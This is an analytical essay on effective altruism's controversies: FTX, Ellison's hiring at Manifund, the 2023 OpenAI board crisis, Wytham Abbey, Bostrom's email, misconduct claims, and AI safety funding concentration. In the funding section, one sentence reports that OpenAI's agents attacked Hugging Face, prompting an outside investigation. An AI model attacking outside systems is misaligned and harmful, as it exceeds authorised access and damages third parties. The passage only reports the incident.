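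FTX was also partly responsible for the 2022 peak. The Future Fund paid for retreats, conferences and fellowships that brought people into the movement, and some of that activity would have stopped when the money ran out even if Bankman-Fried had gone bankrupt without committing fraud. The early fall in trust is therefore better evidence of the fraud's effect than the later fall in numbers is.

### Did the ideas cause the fraud?

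Bankman-Fried had an unusual view of risk. Most people want their second billion dollars much less than their first, so they have good reason to play safe. But a second billion can buy as many malaria nets as the first. He argued that someone who plans to give everything away should therefore take almost any bet that makes money on average, even if it will probably fail. He made a version of this argument on 80,000 Hours' podcast in 2022.

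In March of that year the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an extreme version, asking whether he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried, with some caveats, said he would. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is up by 22%, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. When Cowen objected that he would end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

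Ellison's testimony is the best evidence that he thought this way about honesty too. She told the jury that he was a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is whatever produces the most wellbeing, and that he didn't believe utilitarians could justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal". She said that working with him had gradually made her more willing to lie and steal.

The movement's best-known books warn against doing harm for a good cause. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, MacAskill wrote that calculations that justify such harm are almost never correct in practice. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* warns readers never to feel licensed to do whatever it takes, however high the stakes. When FTX failed, MacAskill pointed to both passages and said that if Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, he had entirely abandoned the movement's principles. MacAskill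 also told Mounk that people confuse effective altruism with more controversial ideas such as utilitarianism. Bankman-Fried was already a utilitarian when he and MacAskill met.

These passages are weak evidence, since people often break rules they have read. Karnofsky had warned of the problem in September 2022, when he wrote that effective altruism is about maximising, that maximising is perilous, and that the movement relied on its members being too sensible to take its central idea to the extreme. When FTX collapsed two months later, it became clear that Sam Bankman-Fried had not been that sensible.

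Bankman-Fried's argument about risk was also wrong by its own utilitarian standards. A very large donor's second billion does less good than the first, because the best opportunities get funded first. And when a donor of his size fails, his customers lose their savings and his grantees lose their funding.

Ordinary greed explains some of what Bankman-Fried did. FTX bought more than $200 million of property in the Bahamas, including a $30 million penthouse where he lived, and he spent heavily on politicians and celebrities. Ellison testified that he had swapped a luxury car for a Toyota because it was better for his image. Days after the collapse, a Vox reporter asked him whether the ethics stuff was mostly a front, and he replied that a lot of it was. He later said he had meant corporate public relations, not his giving.

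Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, makes the broader charge that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. Earning to give does offer a flattering reason to get rich. But greed doesn't fully explain Bankman-Fried, who was giving away half his salary years before he was well known.

MacAskill has since said that he doesn't think the fraud came from a careful calculation. He cites research suggesting that white-collar criminals mostly drift into crime without deliberating. This fits the chaos at Alameda, but it is also the explanation that reflects least badly on MacAskill's philosophy.

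The 2018 walkout is more telling, since Mac Aulay and many of those who left with her were also effective altruists, and they left partly because they thought Bankman-Fried was behaving unethically. People who held the same ideas could clearly refuse to go along with him. Those ideas probably made it easier for him to excuse what he was doing, and Ellison's testimony suggests they did the same for her, but he might well have done it without them.

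The movement probably did more harm by trusting Sam Bankman-Fried than by anything it taught him. His first lenders and employees came from the movement, and its leaders vouched for his character to others.

### What changed, and what didn't

Effective Ventures commissioned an outside investigation, which found no evidence that its trustees knew about the fraud. Britain's Charity Commission opened its own inquiry. MacAskill and Beckstead, who had worked on the Future Fund while serving as trustees, left the boards. Effective Ventures then broke itself up so that a disaster at one project couldn't threaten the rest. By early 2026 only the Centre for Effective Altruism and its grantmaking funds remained, and they planned to leave that year.

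Robinson led the American half of Effective Ventures through the crisis before taking over the Centre. He thinks many of the movement's organisations had cared too much about whether job candidates shared their values and too little about expertise. The Centre now has its own legal, finance and personnel staff.

Other proposals failed. Effective Ventures never published its investigators' full report, and the summary's finding that nobody knew about the fraud leaves open whether leaders should have acted on the earlier warnings. Some prominent members, including the rationalist Rob Bensinger, called for a public investigation into that question, but nobody with the money or authority to run one did so. In early 2023 an anonymous group of members published a long list of reforms, including more democratic control over grants, but the big funders kept control. A public account of who had heard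 what, and what they did about it, would have cost little compared with the losses from the collapse. Without one, it is still hard to tell whether the leaders made an understandable mistake or a negligent one.

### The hiring of Caroline Ellison

Ellison pleaded guilty in December 2022, cooperated with prosecutors and received a two-year sentence. She left custody in January 2026 after about 14 months and has joined Manifund, according to The Block's *Former Alameda CEO Caroline Ellison joins nonprofit charity Manifund* (2026). Manifund is a small charity that funds AI safety and effective altruism projects, with a regranting programme modelled on the Future Fund's.

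Caroline Ellison started a work trial at Manifund in July and a full-time job there in August, dealing with users under the name "Carol". Manifund revealed who she was on September 11 in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026). By then she had built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions, worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Austin Chen, who runs the charity, wrote that he believes in redemption and that she had admitted her faults and served her time. He also felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had paid for the retreat that drew him into the movement and the conference where he met his wife. Ellison apologised again for what she did at FTX and said she understood why people might not want to work with her.

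The first commenters were furious. Cate Hall called it truly terrible judgment that would hurt many other organisations. Another reader complained that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had considered any other candidates.

Robinson replied in a statement that he also believes in second chances, but that trust has to be earned, and that going straight from prison for financial crimes to a job with influence over charitable money was too much too soon. He wrote that the Centre would not hire anyone with a recent fraud conviction for a finance role, regardless of the publicity, and would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events. He estimated that FTX had cost the movement tens of millions of dollars and years of people's work.

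Chen called the Centre's response entirely reasonable and apologised for making its staff's lives harder. He pointed out that Manifund has two full-time employees and moves about $10 million a year, a tiny part of what the movement gives.

The timing was especially awkward because FTX's estate is suing Manifund. In 2022, the Future Fund gave $500,000 for a scheme that let successful players on Manifold, a prediction market Austin Chen co-founded, choose charities to support. Protos' *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* reports that the estate is now seeking at least $1,508,000 from Manifold and Manifund. Chen says that most of the grant went to charities, including about $61,000 to GiveWell, and that he offered to return what was left. He has considered contributing his own money to a settlement.

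Robinson's argument is stronger, mainly because Ellison's job was at an organization that asks donors to trust it. She could have earned a living and used her skills in many places that don't. Chen's case for giving her a second chance is reasonable, but for two months his users dealt with "Carol" without knowing she was Caroline Ellison, so they couldn't decide for themselves whether to trust her. Chen admits this compromised Manifund's transparency, though he still defends the pseudonym.

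Within days, Chen was openly wondering whether the hire could force Manifund to close, according to Protos' *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*. On November 19, Netflix released *The Altruists*, an eight-part drama about FTX with Julia Garner as Ellison (Derschowitz, *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?*, 2026). Four days later, Jacobin put a photograph of Ellison at the top of its article accusing effective altruists of mostly funding one another.

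## Which other controversies have damaged its name?

A year after FTX failed, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, prominent technology investors blamed effective altruism, before anyone outside the board knew why it had acted. By then the movement had also been through three smaller scandals, over a manor house, an old racist email and sexual misconduct.

### Who sat on OpenAI's board

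OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, so they could in principle act against investors' interests. Three directors had left earlier that year, and six remained.

| Director | Position | Ties to effective altruism | Voted to fire Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
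| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None | No |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman | None | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | None known | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of the website Quora | Indirect: on the board of Dustin Moskovitz's software company, Asana | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Policy researcher at Georgetown University | Led a student group, then worked at Open Philanthropy | Yes |
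| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Had been a trustee of Effective Ventures | Yes |

Toner joined in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky gave up the seat that had come with Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant.

### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the four directors fired Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

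The board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Shear said he had asked why the board removed Altman before he accepted the job, and that it hadn't done so over any specific disagreement about safety. His statement got little attention, partly because he had called for slower AI development.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless Altman came back. Many of them believed in him, but they also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter too, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). By Tuesday night the directors had agreed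 to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

### The reasons that came out later

The early explanations centred on Altman's communication with the board, particularly about safety. Complaints from his own executives emerged later, as Fortune (2025) describes.

In May 2024, Toner gave her first long interview about the firing. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She said the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also said he had hidden his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and misinformed the board about the company's safety procedures.

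The most detailed evidence came from the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had sent to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. He began the memo by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with him.

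Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In recorded testimony played to the jury at the trial in May 2026, Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner told the jury that there had been "no one single cause". The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies and a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty.

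Altman told the court that he is honest and trustworthy. OpenAI won the case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026), but the jury was asked to decide Musk's claims, not whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

Some of the evidence against Altman is second-hand. Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked Murati's stories with the people involved. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying about a safety review for the model GPT-4 Turbo, but when a lawyer asked whether the model had gone through the review, he didn't know. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Even so, four directors and a senior executive described similar behaviour, and Murati had no obvious reason to want a safety-minded board in charge of her company.

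### The outside review

After Altman returned, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024:

- The firing followed a loss of trust between the old board and Altman.
- It did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.
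- The board had the authority to fire Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".
- The directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns. They did not expect to destabilise the company.

OpenAI never released the full report, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The committee worked for a board already committed to Altman, so it had reason to want a reassuring answer. But the summary's explanation for the firing matches that of the directors who lost the dispute. In a statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

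Toner's complaint about safety procedures doesn't really contradict the finding about product safety, because a director can fire a chief executive for misleading her about a safety process without believing that any product is dangerous.

### Was it an effective altruist coup?

The idea spread over the first weekend. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value ("decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down). Roberts (2023), who quoted him, expected the affair to make the movement even less popular. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* pointed to a director's "deep ties" to effective altruism.

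Some evidence supports the coup theory. Toner and McCauley cast two of the four votes to fire Altman, and the vote would probably have failed if his allies had held either of their seats. The day after the firing, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders run the combined company. Sutskever recalled that he opposed the merger, that the other directors were much more open to it and that Toner was the most supportive. He also recalled that when executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with its mission.

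Her remark horrified employees, and it does sound like it came from someone who cared much less about the company than about the risks of AI. But in its charter, OpenAI says that its primary duty is to humanity and promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that gets close to artificial general intelligence first. A director with no connection to effective altruism could have given the same answer based on the charter, though I suspect few would have.

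The evidence suggests that effective altruists did not start the effort to remove Altman. Sutskever had wanted him gone long before the vote, and Murati supplied Sutskever's material. Neither was known as an effective altruist. Sutskever thought D'Angelo was most likely the person who asked him for the memo.

Sutskever and Toner weren't close allies either. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared Anthropic's caution favourably with OpenAI's. Sutskever thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish this, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. This recent disagreement makes a conspiracy between them less plausible.

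OpenAI's lawyer tried to establish a link to Anthropic in the deposition. She questioned Sutskever about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy, its connection to Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. When she asked whether Anthropic had contacted any director that November, he said he had heard speculation but nothing definitive. The merger talks he described took place after the vote and ended very quickly.

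Two OpenAI directors with ties to effective altruism joined two without them to fire a chief executive whom all four had stopped trusting. The common claim that effective altruists seized the company to slow AI down is therefore mostly wrong. The movement's ideas probably did affect how much the two directors with ties to it thought his honesty mattered, since people who expect AI to be dangerous have more reason than most to worry about a chief executive who misleads his board. McCauley testified that the board had growing doubts about its oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

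OpenAI's directors brought some of the suspicion on themselves by giving the public one vague sentence and then saying almost nothing during the week when people were forming their opinions. Sutskever thought they had rushed because they were inexperienced. If they had published even two or three examples of Altman's behaviour, the public would have had a much stronger alternative to the coup story.

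### Effective accelerationism

The firing also boosted a rival slogan, effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose supporters believe people should develop technology, especially AI, as fast as they can. It began online in 2022. Karen Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book on OpenAI, that it started largely as a joke at effective altruism's expense. Its best-known promoter posted as "Beff Jezos" until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

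Verdon's argument starts from thermodynamics. Living things survive by capturing energy and using it up, and more complex systems, such as civilisations, capture more of it. He concludes that the universe tends towards growth and that people should help it along. But the second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, since a tendency in nature can be bad for the people living through it, as with a plague, which also spreads by capturing energy.

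Most supporters seem to care more about simpler arguments. They say technology has made people much richer and healthier, so delaying AI means people will die of diseases it could have cured. They also fear that safety rules would put AI in the hands of a few companies and officials. Effective altruists can accept the first point and still want to go slowly, because a cure that arrives five years late is a smaller loss than human extinction. The fear about control is harder to answer, and some AI safety researchers share it.

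The slogan "e/acc" already had wealthy supporters before the OpenAI crisis. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that praised Beff Jezos by name and listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to his online name. After the firing, they could argue that cautious people had nearly wrecked the most exciting company in the industry. Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's early investors, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back AI's benefits for the world.

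People began to sort the industry into "Doomers" and "Boomers". Hao thinks the two camps have more in common than they admit, since both treat very powerful AI as nearly inevitable and think they should be the ones to steer it.

It's difficult to say how much standing the movement lost in that week, because nobody surveyed founders and investors before and after it, and Hao dates the movement's fall from fashion in the industry to FTX a year earlier. The hostility also had limits. Amazon put another $2.75 billion into Anthropic in March 2024, so investors who disliked the label could evidently tolerate a company with many ties to the movement. But the suspicion lasted, and in autumn 2026 the Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", which Gyauch-Lewis treats as the start of the movement's fight with the Trump administration.

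### Wytham Abbey

Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million to host conferences and workshops, using a grant from Open Philanthropy. The purchase became widely known in late 2022, just after FTX failed, and many people assumed that Bankman-Fried had paid for it. He hadn't, but buying what looked like a stately home still seemed extravagant for a movement famous for counting the cost of malaria nets.

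Owen Cotton-Barratt, the trustee behind the project, defended it on the movement's online forum. He and Open Philanthropy argued that hiring venues is expensive, that good workshops change what people work on, and that a house can be resold.

The real cost of the house depends heavily on its resale value. At $5,000 per life, £15 million (roughly $20 million) would save about 4,000 people. But if the house kept its value, the main costs would be running it and doing without the money in the meantime. At an assumed return of 5% a year, doing without the money would cost £750,000 a year, or enough to save around 200 lives. This is still a lot to pay for a venue. It would be worthwhile only if the workshops there were much better than the same workshops in a hotel, and nobody published evidence that they were.

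In 2024 Effective Ventures closed the venue and put the house up for sale. The venue had run for about two years, so any loss on the sale would make those workshops very expensive.

### Bostrom's email and the end of his institute

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom published an email he had sent to a futurists' mailing list in 1996, when he was a student. He had heard that somebody was searching the list's archives. In the email he claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur while discussing how others would react to such a claim.

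Bostrom apologised and called the email disgusting, but he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups because, he said, it wasn't his field. Many readers found this worse than a plain retraction. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words and said that all people count equally. Members of the movement argued for weeks about whether the Centre had been too harsh or Bostrom too evasive. Oxford University investigated. According to a letter he put on his website, the university told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

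Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, and he left the university then. The email can't have helped, but the institute was already shrinking because of a long quarrel over administration. According to the institute's own account, the philosophy faculty, which housed it, stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, more than two years before the email came out. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

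### Accusations of sexual misconduct

In February 2023 Time published an investigation in which seven women described misconduct in and around the movement, ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Several blamed the way its members mixed work with private life. Hao describes the same pattern in Silicon Valley, where effective altruists largely worked, lived and slept with one another. A woman who complained about a man might therefore lose her friends, housing and chance of a grant.

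One woman told Time that an influential figure had flown her to Britain for a job interview and put her up in his home, where he made a crude sexual remark. Later that month Cotton-Barratt said he was the man. He apologised and resigned as a trustee of Effective Ventures.

The Centre's community health team, which deals with complaints, had known about the incident since 2021. Effective Ventures hired outside lawyers to examine his behaviour and how the team had handled it. The team also said it had already known about some of the other cases and had banned some of the accused from its events.

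Time's article can't show whether misconduct was more common among effective altruists than at places like technology startups or university departments. Some of the accused also belonged to the wider rationalist scene around San Francisco and had only loose ties to the movement. But even if misconduct was no more common in the movement than elsewhere, its own institutions failed, because a leading trustee kept his position for about two years after the complaints team learned what he had done.

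### What reached AI safety work

The OpenAI crisis did the most direct damage to AI safety. People from the movement lost both of their seats on the six-member board of the most important AI company in the world. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors didn't have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team, which prepared for highly advanced AI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping such systems under human control.

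The firing may have sped this up, but Campbell had watched the company shift from research to products over several years, and commercial pressure might have ended both teams anyway. OpenAI also added Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI safety, to its board in August 2024. The two lost seats probably mattered less than they had seemed to, since the directors could not uphold their decision for even a week.

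When the Future of Humanity Institute closed, the field lost a place where researchers could spend years on questions that no company would pay for. By then, many of the institute's former staff had moved to AI companies, government or newer institutes. The email mostly hurt Bostrom's reputation and the movement's, and I know of no AI safety project that stopped because of it. Wytham Abbey was also mainly an embarrassment, though the funder that paid for it also paid for much of the field's research.

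The misconduct mainly harmed the women who experienced it, but it probably also led some women to leave AI safety or never join it. The field recruits heavily through retreats, shared houses and personal recommendations, which are the settings that several of the women described. Nobody has counted how many women left or stayed away because of it.

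## What follows from relying on a few large donors?

Around 70% of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 passed through one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A field with such a large donor can grow very fast, as AI safety has, but it can also lose a whole area of work when the donor changes his mind, as happened in 2024.

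### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026. In millions of dollars, its figures add up as follows:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
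| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Eight smaller funders | 32 | 238 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

These numbers are rough. The table counts some money twice because funders give to one another, and it leaves out company and government spending. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving also includes a fund that covers other catastrophes. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 spending on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million. Using that figure lowers Coefficient Giving's share of the total from 72% to 69%. In August 2026 alone, it committed another $352 million.

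Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype, is the best-known donor after Moskovitz and Tuna, but he gives far less. His Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about 86% of its 2025 money on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), or around 5% of the field's total. The fund is the main alternative to Moskovitz's money, but in 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn in financing it, contributing $29 million to its main round alongside Tallinn's $34 million.

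The OpenAI Foundation may become the second-largest funder, but Manifund's $250 million figure for it is an estimate, and by November the foundation hadn't published a list of its AI safety grants. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) pointed out that the other big funders have all been in the field for a long time. The recent growth in public attention to AI has brought in few new donors.

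### Does health still get more than AI?

Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in autumn 2026 that for many years global health and development has received "much more money than AI". Figures up to 2024 support him. Longterm Wiki (2026) cites an analysis that found about 12% of Open Philanthropy's giving up to 2024 went to AI safety. GiveWell (2025) reports directing $397 million to global health and development in 2024, while Coefficient Giving, Tallinn's fund and Longview together gave roughly $240 million to AI safety.

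In 2025 the gap between health and AI safety funding closed. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) records $418 million in grants. Coefficient Giving's public records show about $150 million for health and development, but GiveWell's total may already include some of that. Health therefore received between $418 million and $568 million, and AI safety received between $508 million and $566 million. Counting smaller donors might put health ahead, but not by enough to say it received "much more".

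AI will probably receive more than global health in 2026. GiveWell expects to grant about $1 billion, most of it from Coefficient Giving, which is also on track to commit over $1 billion to AI. The other AI funders in the table, excluding the OpenAI Foundation, expect to give another $600 million. Coefficient Giving is expanding its other health programmes but hasn't published a total for them. These figures are commitments, so some of the money will go out later.

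Robinson's claim is still true if you count donors outside the movement. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organization was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation in 2025 (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

Nobody publishes a comparable total for animal welfare. By Jacobin's count, Coefficient Giving made $840 million in grants in 2025, including $490 million for long-term risks and $150 million for global health. The remaining $200 million covered farmed animals, housing, scientific research and everything else, so animals got less than a quarter of the total. The members surveyed in 2024 wanted a much more even split, but they don't decide where this money goes.

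Health and AI funding also depend on each other more than they used to, so a crash in AI shares could cut spending on bed nets. Coefficient Giving calls its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations a one-off surge. It expects to give much more to global health in the coming years, but says this depends on "some extremely volatile assets". It also sees a reason to spend health money sooner, because if AI goes well, the world could become so rich that the poor need less help later. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) calls the grant outstanding but warns that the movement's two largest health funders now depend on the same source of wealth.

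### How one donor's worries shape a field

When one funder supplies most of the money, a rejection from it can end a project. People who want to start something learn what the funder likes and plan accordingly, so its preferences also shape proposals it never sees.

Few people make these funding decisions. Coefficient Giving has about 43 grantmaking staff on teams focused on AI, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year.

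Relying on a few large donors has advantages. A government agency or an ordinary foundation would probably not have backed Redwood Research when AI control was an obscure idea. Coefficient Giving gave it $36.6 million in November 2025. TNW reports that the following summer, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating alongside two METR researchers. An investigation that OpenAI had paid for would have been hard to trust.

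The disadvantages are harder to see, because nobody keeps a list of projects that never started. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports her accusation but no evidence about the motive. A grantmaker can have many reasons to turn down a protest group, but whatever the reason, Elmore can't go to another funder of the same size.

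Tallinn has different priorities, including speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, so groups that want to restrict AI have somewhere else to apply. But in October 2026 his fund publicly withdrew a grant recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth over public statements it called objectionable and disturbing. It has also said it won't recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI.

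The fund now consults a panel of outside organisations on contested grants. One of them is FAR.AI, a safety research group that names the fund among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The panel can't approve or veto grants, but in a field this small it's hard to find an adviser who isn't also a grantee.

### What Moskovitz stopped funding in 2024

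In June 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would stop funding several areas it had supported through Open Philanthropy. These included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp, work on whether AI systems might be conscious, and parts of the rationalist community.

Open Philanthropy said these areas had made up less than 5% of its annual grants, so perhaps $30 million a year, but losing that money badly hurt some recipients. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, lost one of its largest funders while it was also dealing with FTX's estate, and ended the year asking the public for $3 million. Groups working on shrimp and wild animal welfare had to look for other donors.

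Good Ventures said it wanted to concentrate on fewer things. Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation on the movement's online forum. He thought the phrase "PR risk" was too narrow, but reputation was clearly part of his reasoning. When he tried to persuade other rich people to donate to help farmed animals, they questioned him about unrelated controversies, and the animals got less help as a result. He also had limited time and energy to defend unpopular grants.

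These are reasonable grounds for a donor to act on. Moskovitz doesn't owe anyone a grant, and the previous few years had shown that a scandal in one area can hurt the others. But his reasons had little to do with how much good the work did. Effective altruists are supposed to choose neglected causes, and many causes are neglected because they're embarrassing. When the main donor avoids embarrassment, the work that does the most good per dollar may go unfunded.

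Other donors covered some of the gap, and Moskovitz has partly returned. In 2026 he promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking system announced by Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka. Its evaluators include Habryka and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Moskovitz seems willing to fund rationalists' projects again if someone else chooses them.

### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

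Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it wanted donors to stop thinking of it as Moskovitz and Tuna's private office. It now runs separate funds for subjects such as AI, farmed animals and global health, and anyone giving more than $250,000 a year can join them.

The desire for more donors explains the organisation's name change better than a wish to distance itself from effective altruism. The old name didn't mention effective altruism either, and Berger says his organisation still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. But the timing does raise suspicion, and Berger told Smith that the effective altruism label has "a lot of baggage" and has taken many reputational hits.

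A wider group of donors would also make another withdrawal like the one in 2024 less damaging, because staff could offer an unpopular project to another donor. Coefficient Giving has made some progress. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion the organization directed in 2025, at least twice what they gave the year before. Good Ventures still supplied up to four-fifths of the 2025 total. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that it wanted the field to depend less on any single funder, "including us".

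### Is the movement funding itself?

Jacobin argued in November 2026 that effective altruists increasingly give to other effective altruists. In its view, malaria nets are good advertising, but most of the money goes to AI safety conferences, fellowships and think tanks, which give a small group of privileged people interesting jobs.

Jacobin's figures come from the *EA Grants Database*, a website that uses a script to collect what funders have published. The database is missing a lot. Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion in 2025, at least $160 million more than Jacobin found, and funders often publish grants months late. Commenters on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), an earlier attempt to track this spending, also warned that records for 2025 were incomplete.

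The missing grants probably don't change Jacobin's main result. Even if all $160 million had gone to global health, health would have received 31% of Coefficient Giving's money and long-term risks 49%. But Coefficient Giving is only part of the movement, and when GiveWell's other donors are included, health and AI received about the same amount that year.

A bigger problem is that Jacobin's totals show which causes received money, while the accusation is about which people received it. To test that, someone would have to count how many recipients were effective altruists before they got a grant, and nobody has published such a count. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal for mathematics and hardly needed the movement to give him a career. But Coefficient Giving also pays for student groups, courses and career advice that lead people to organisations it funds. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation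 that received a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025, now runs one of the funder's former grant programmes. Berger mentions in his annual letter that his wife has joined the staff of MATS, another grantee.

Close ties like these make it harder for people to say that a friend's project isn't working, but they don't show that the projects are useless. Cancer charities also pay for conferences and give fellowships to people who know one another, and people generally accept this as long as patients benefit. Some of the movement's spending on itself also brings in money for outsiders. Giving What We Can, for example, estimates that it raises several times what it spends.

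Jacobin also says AI safety fails the movement's own tests, citing Anthropic's huge valuation as evidence that the problem isn't neglected. But that valuation reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn and doesn't measure spending on AI safety. Jacobin has a stronger argument if it means that the field has plenty of money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main thing holding it back, so another donor's dollar probably achieves less than it did in 2018.

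On tractability, Jacobin notes that many people worried about AI see no technical plan for making it safe. That is a serious point, but work can reduce a risk without removing it. Coefficient Giving thinks better AI models have made safety experiments easier, though it has an obvious interest in believing so. Jacobin doesn't offer a way to tell who is right.

### Journalists and think tanks

The same donors pay for some of the journalism and research that the public relies on to understand AI. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI. Tarbell, which publishes Transformer and pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms, has also received money from Longview Philanthropy. In 2026 Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, and journalists and officials often use Epoch's data on AI progress. The Future of Life Institute,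 another safety group, funds people who make videos and other online content about AI's dangers.

Transformer handles this fairly well. Its article on where Anthropic employees' money might go discloses its funding from Coefficient Giving and notes that a man it cites has donated to Tarbell, so readers can weigh the article with those ties in mind. Transformer also printed Elmore's accusation against its main funder.

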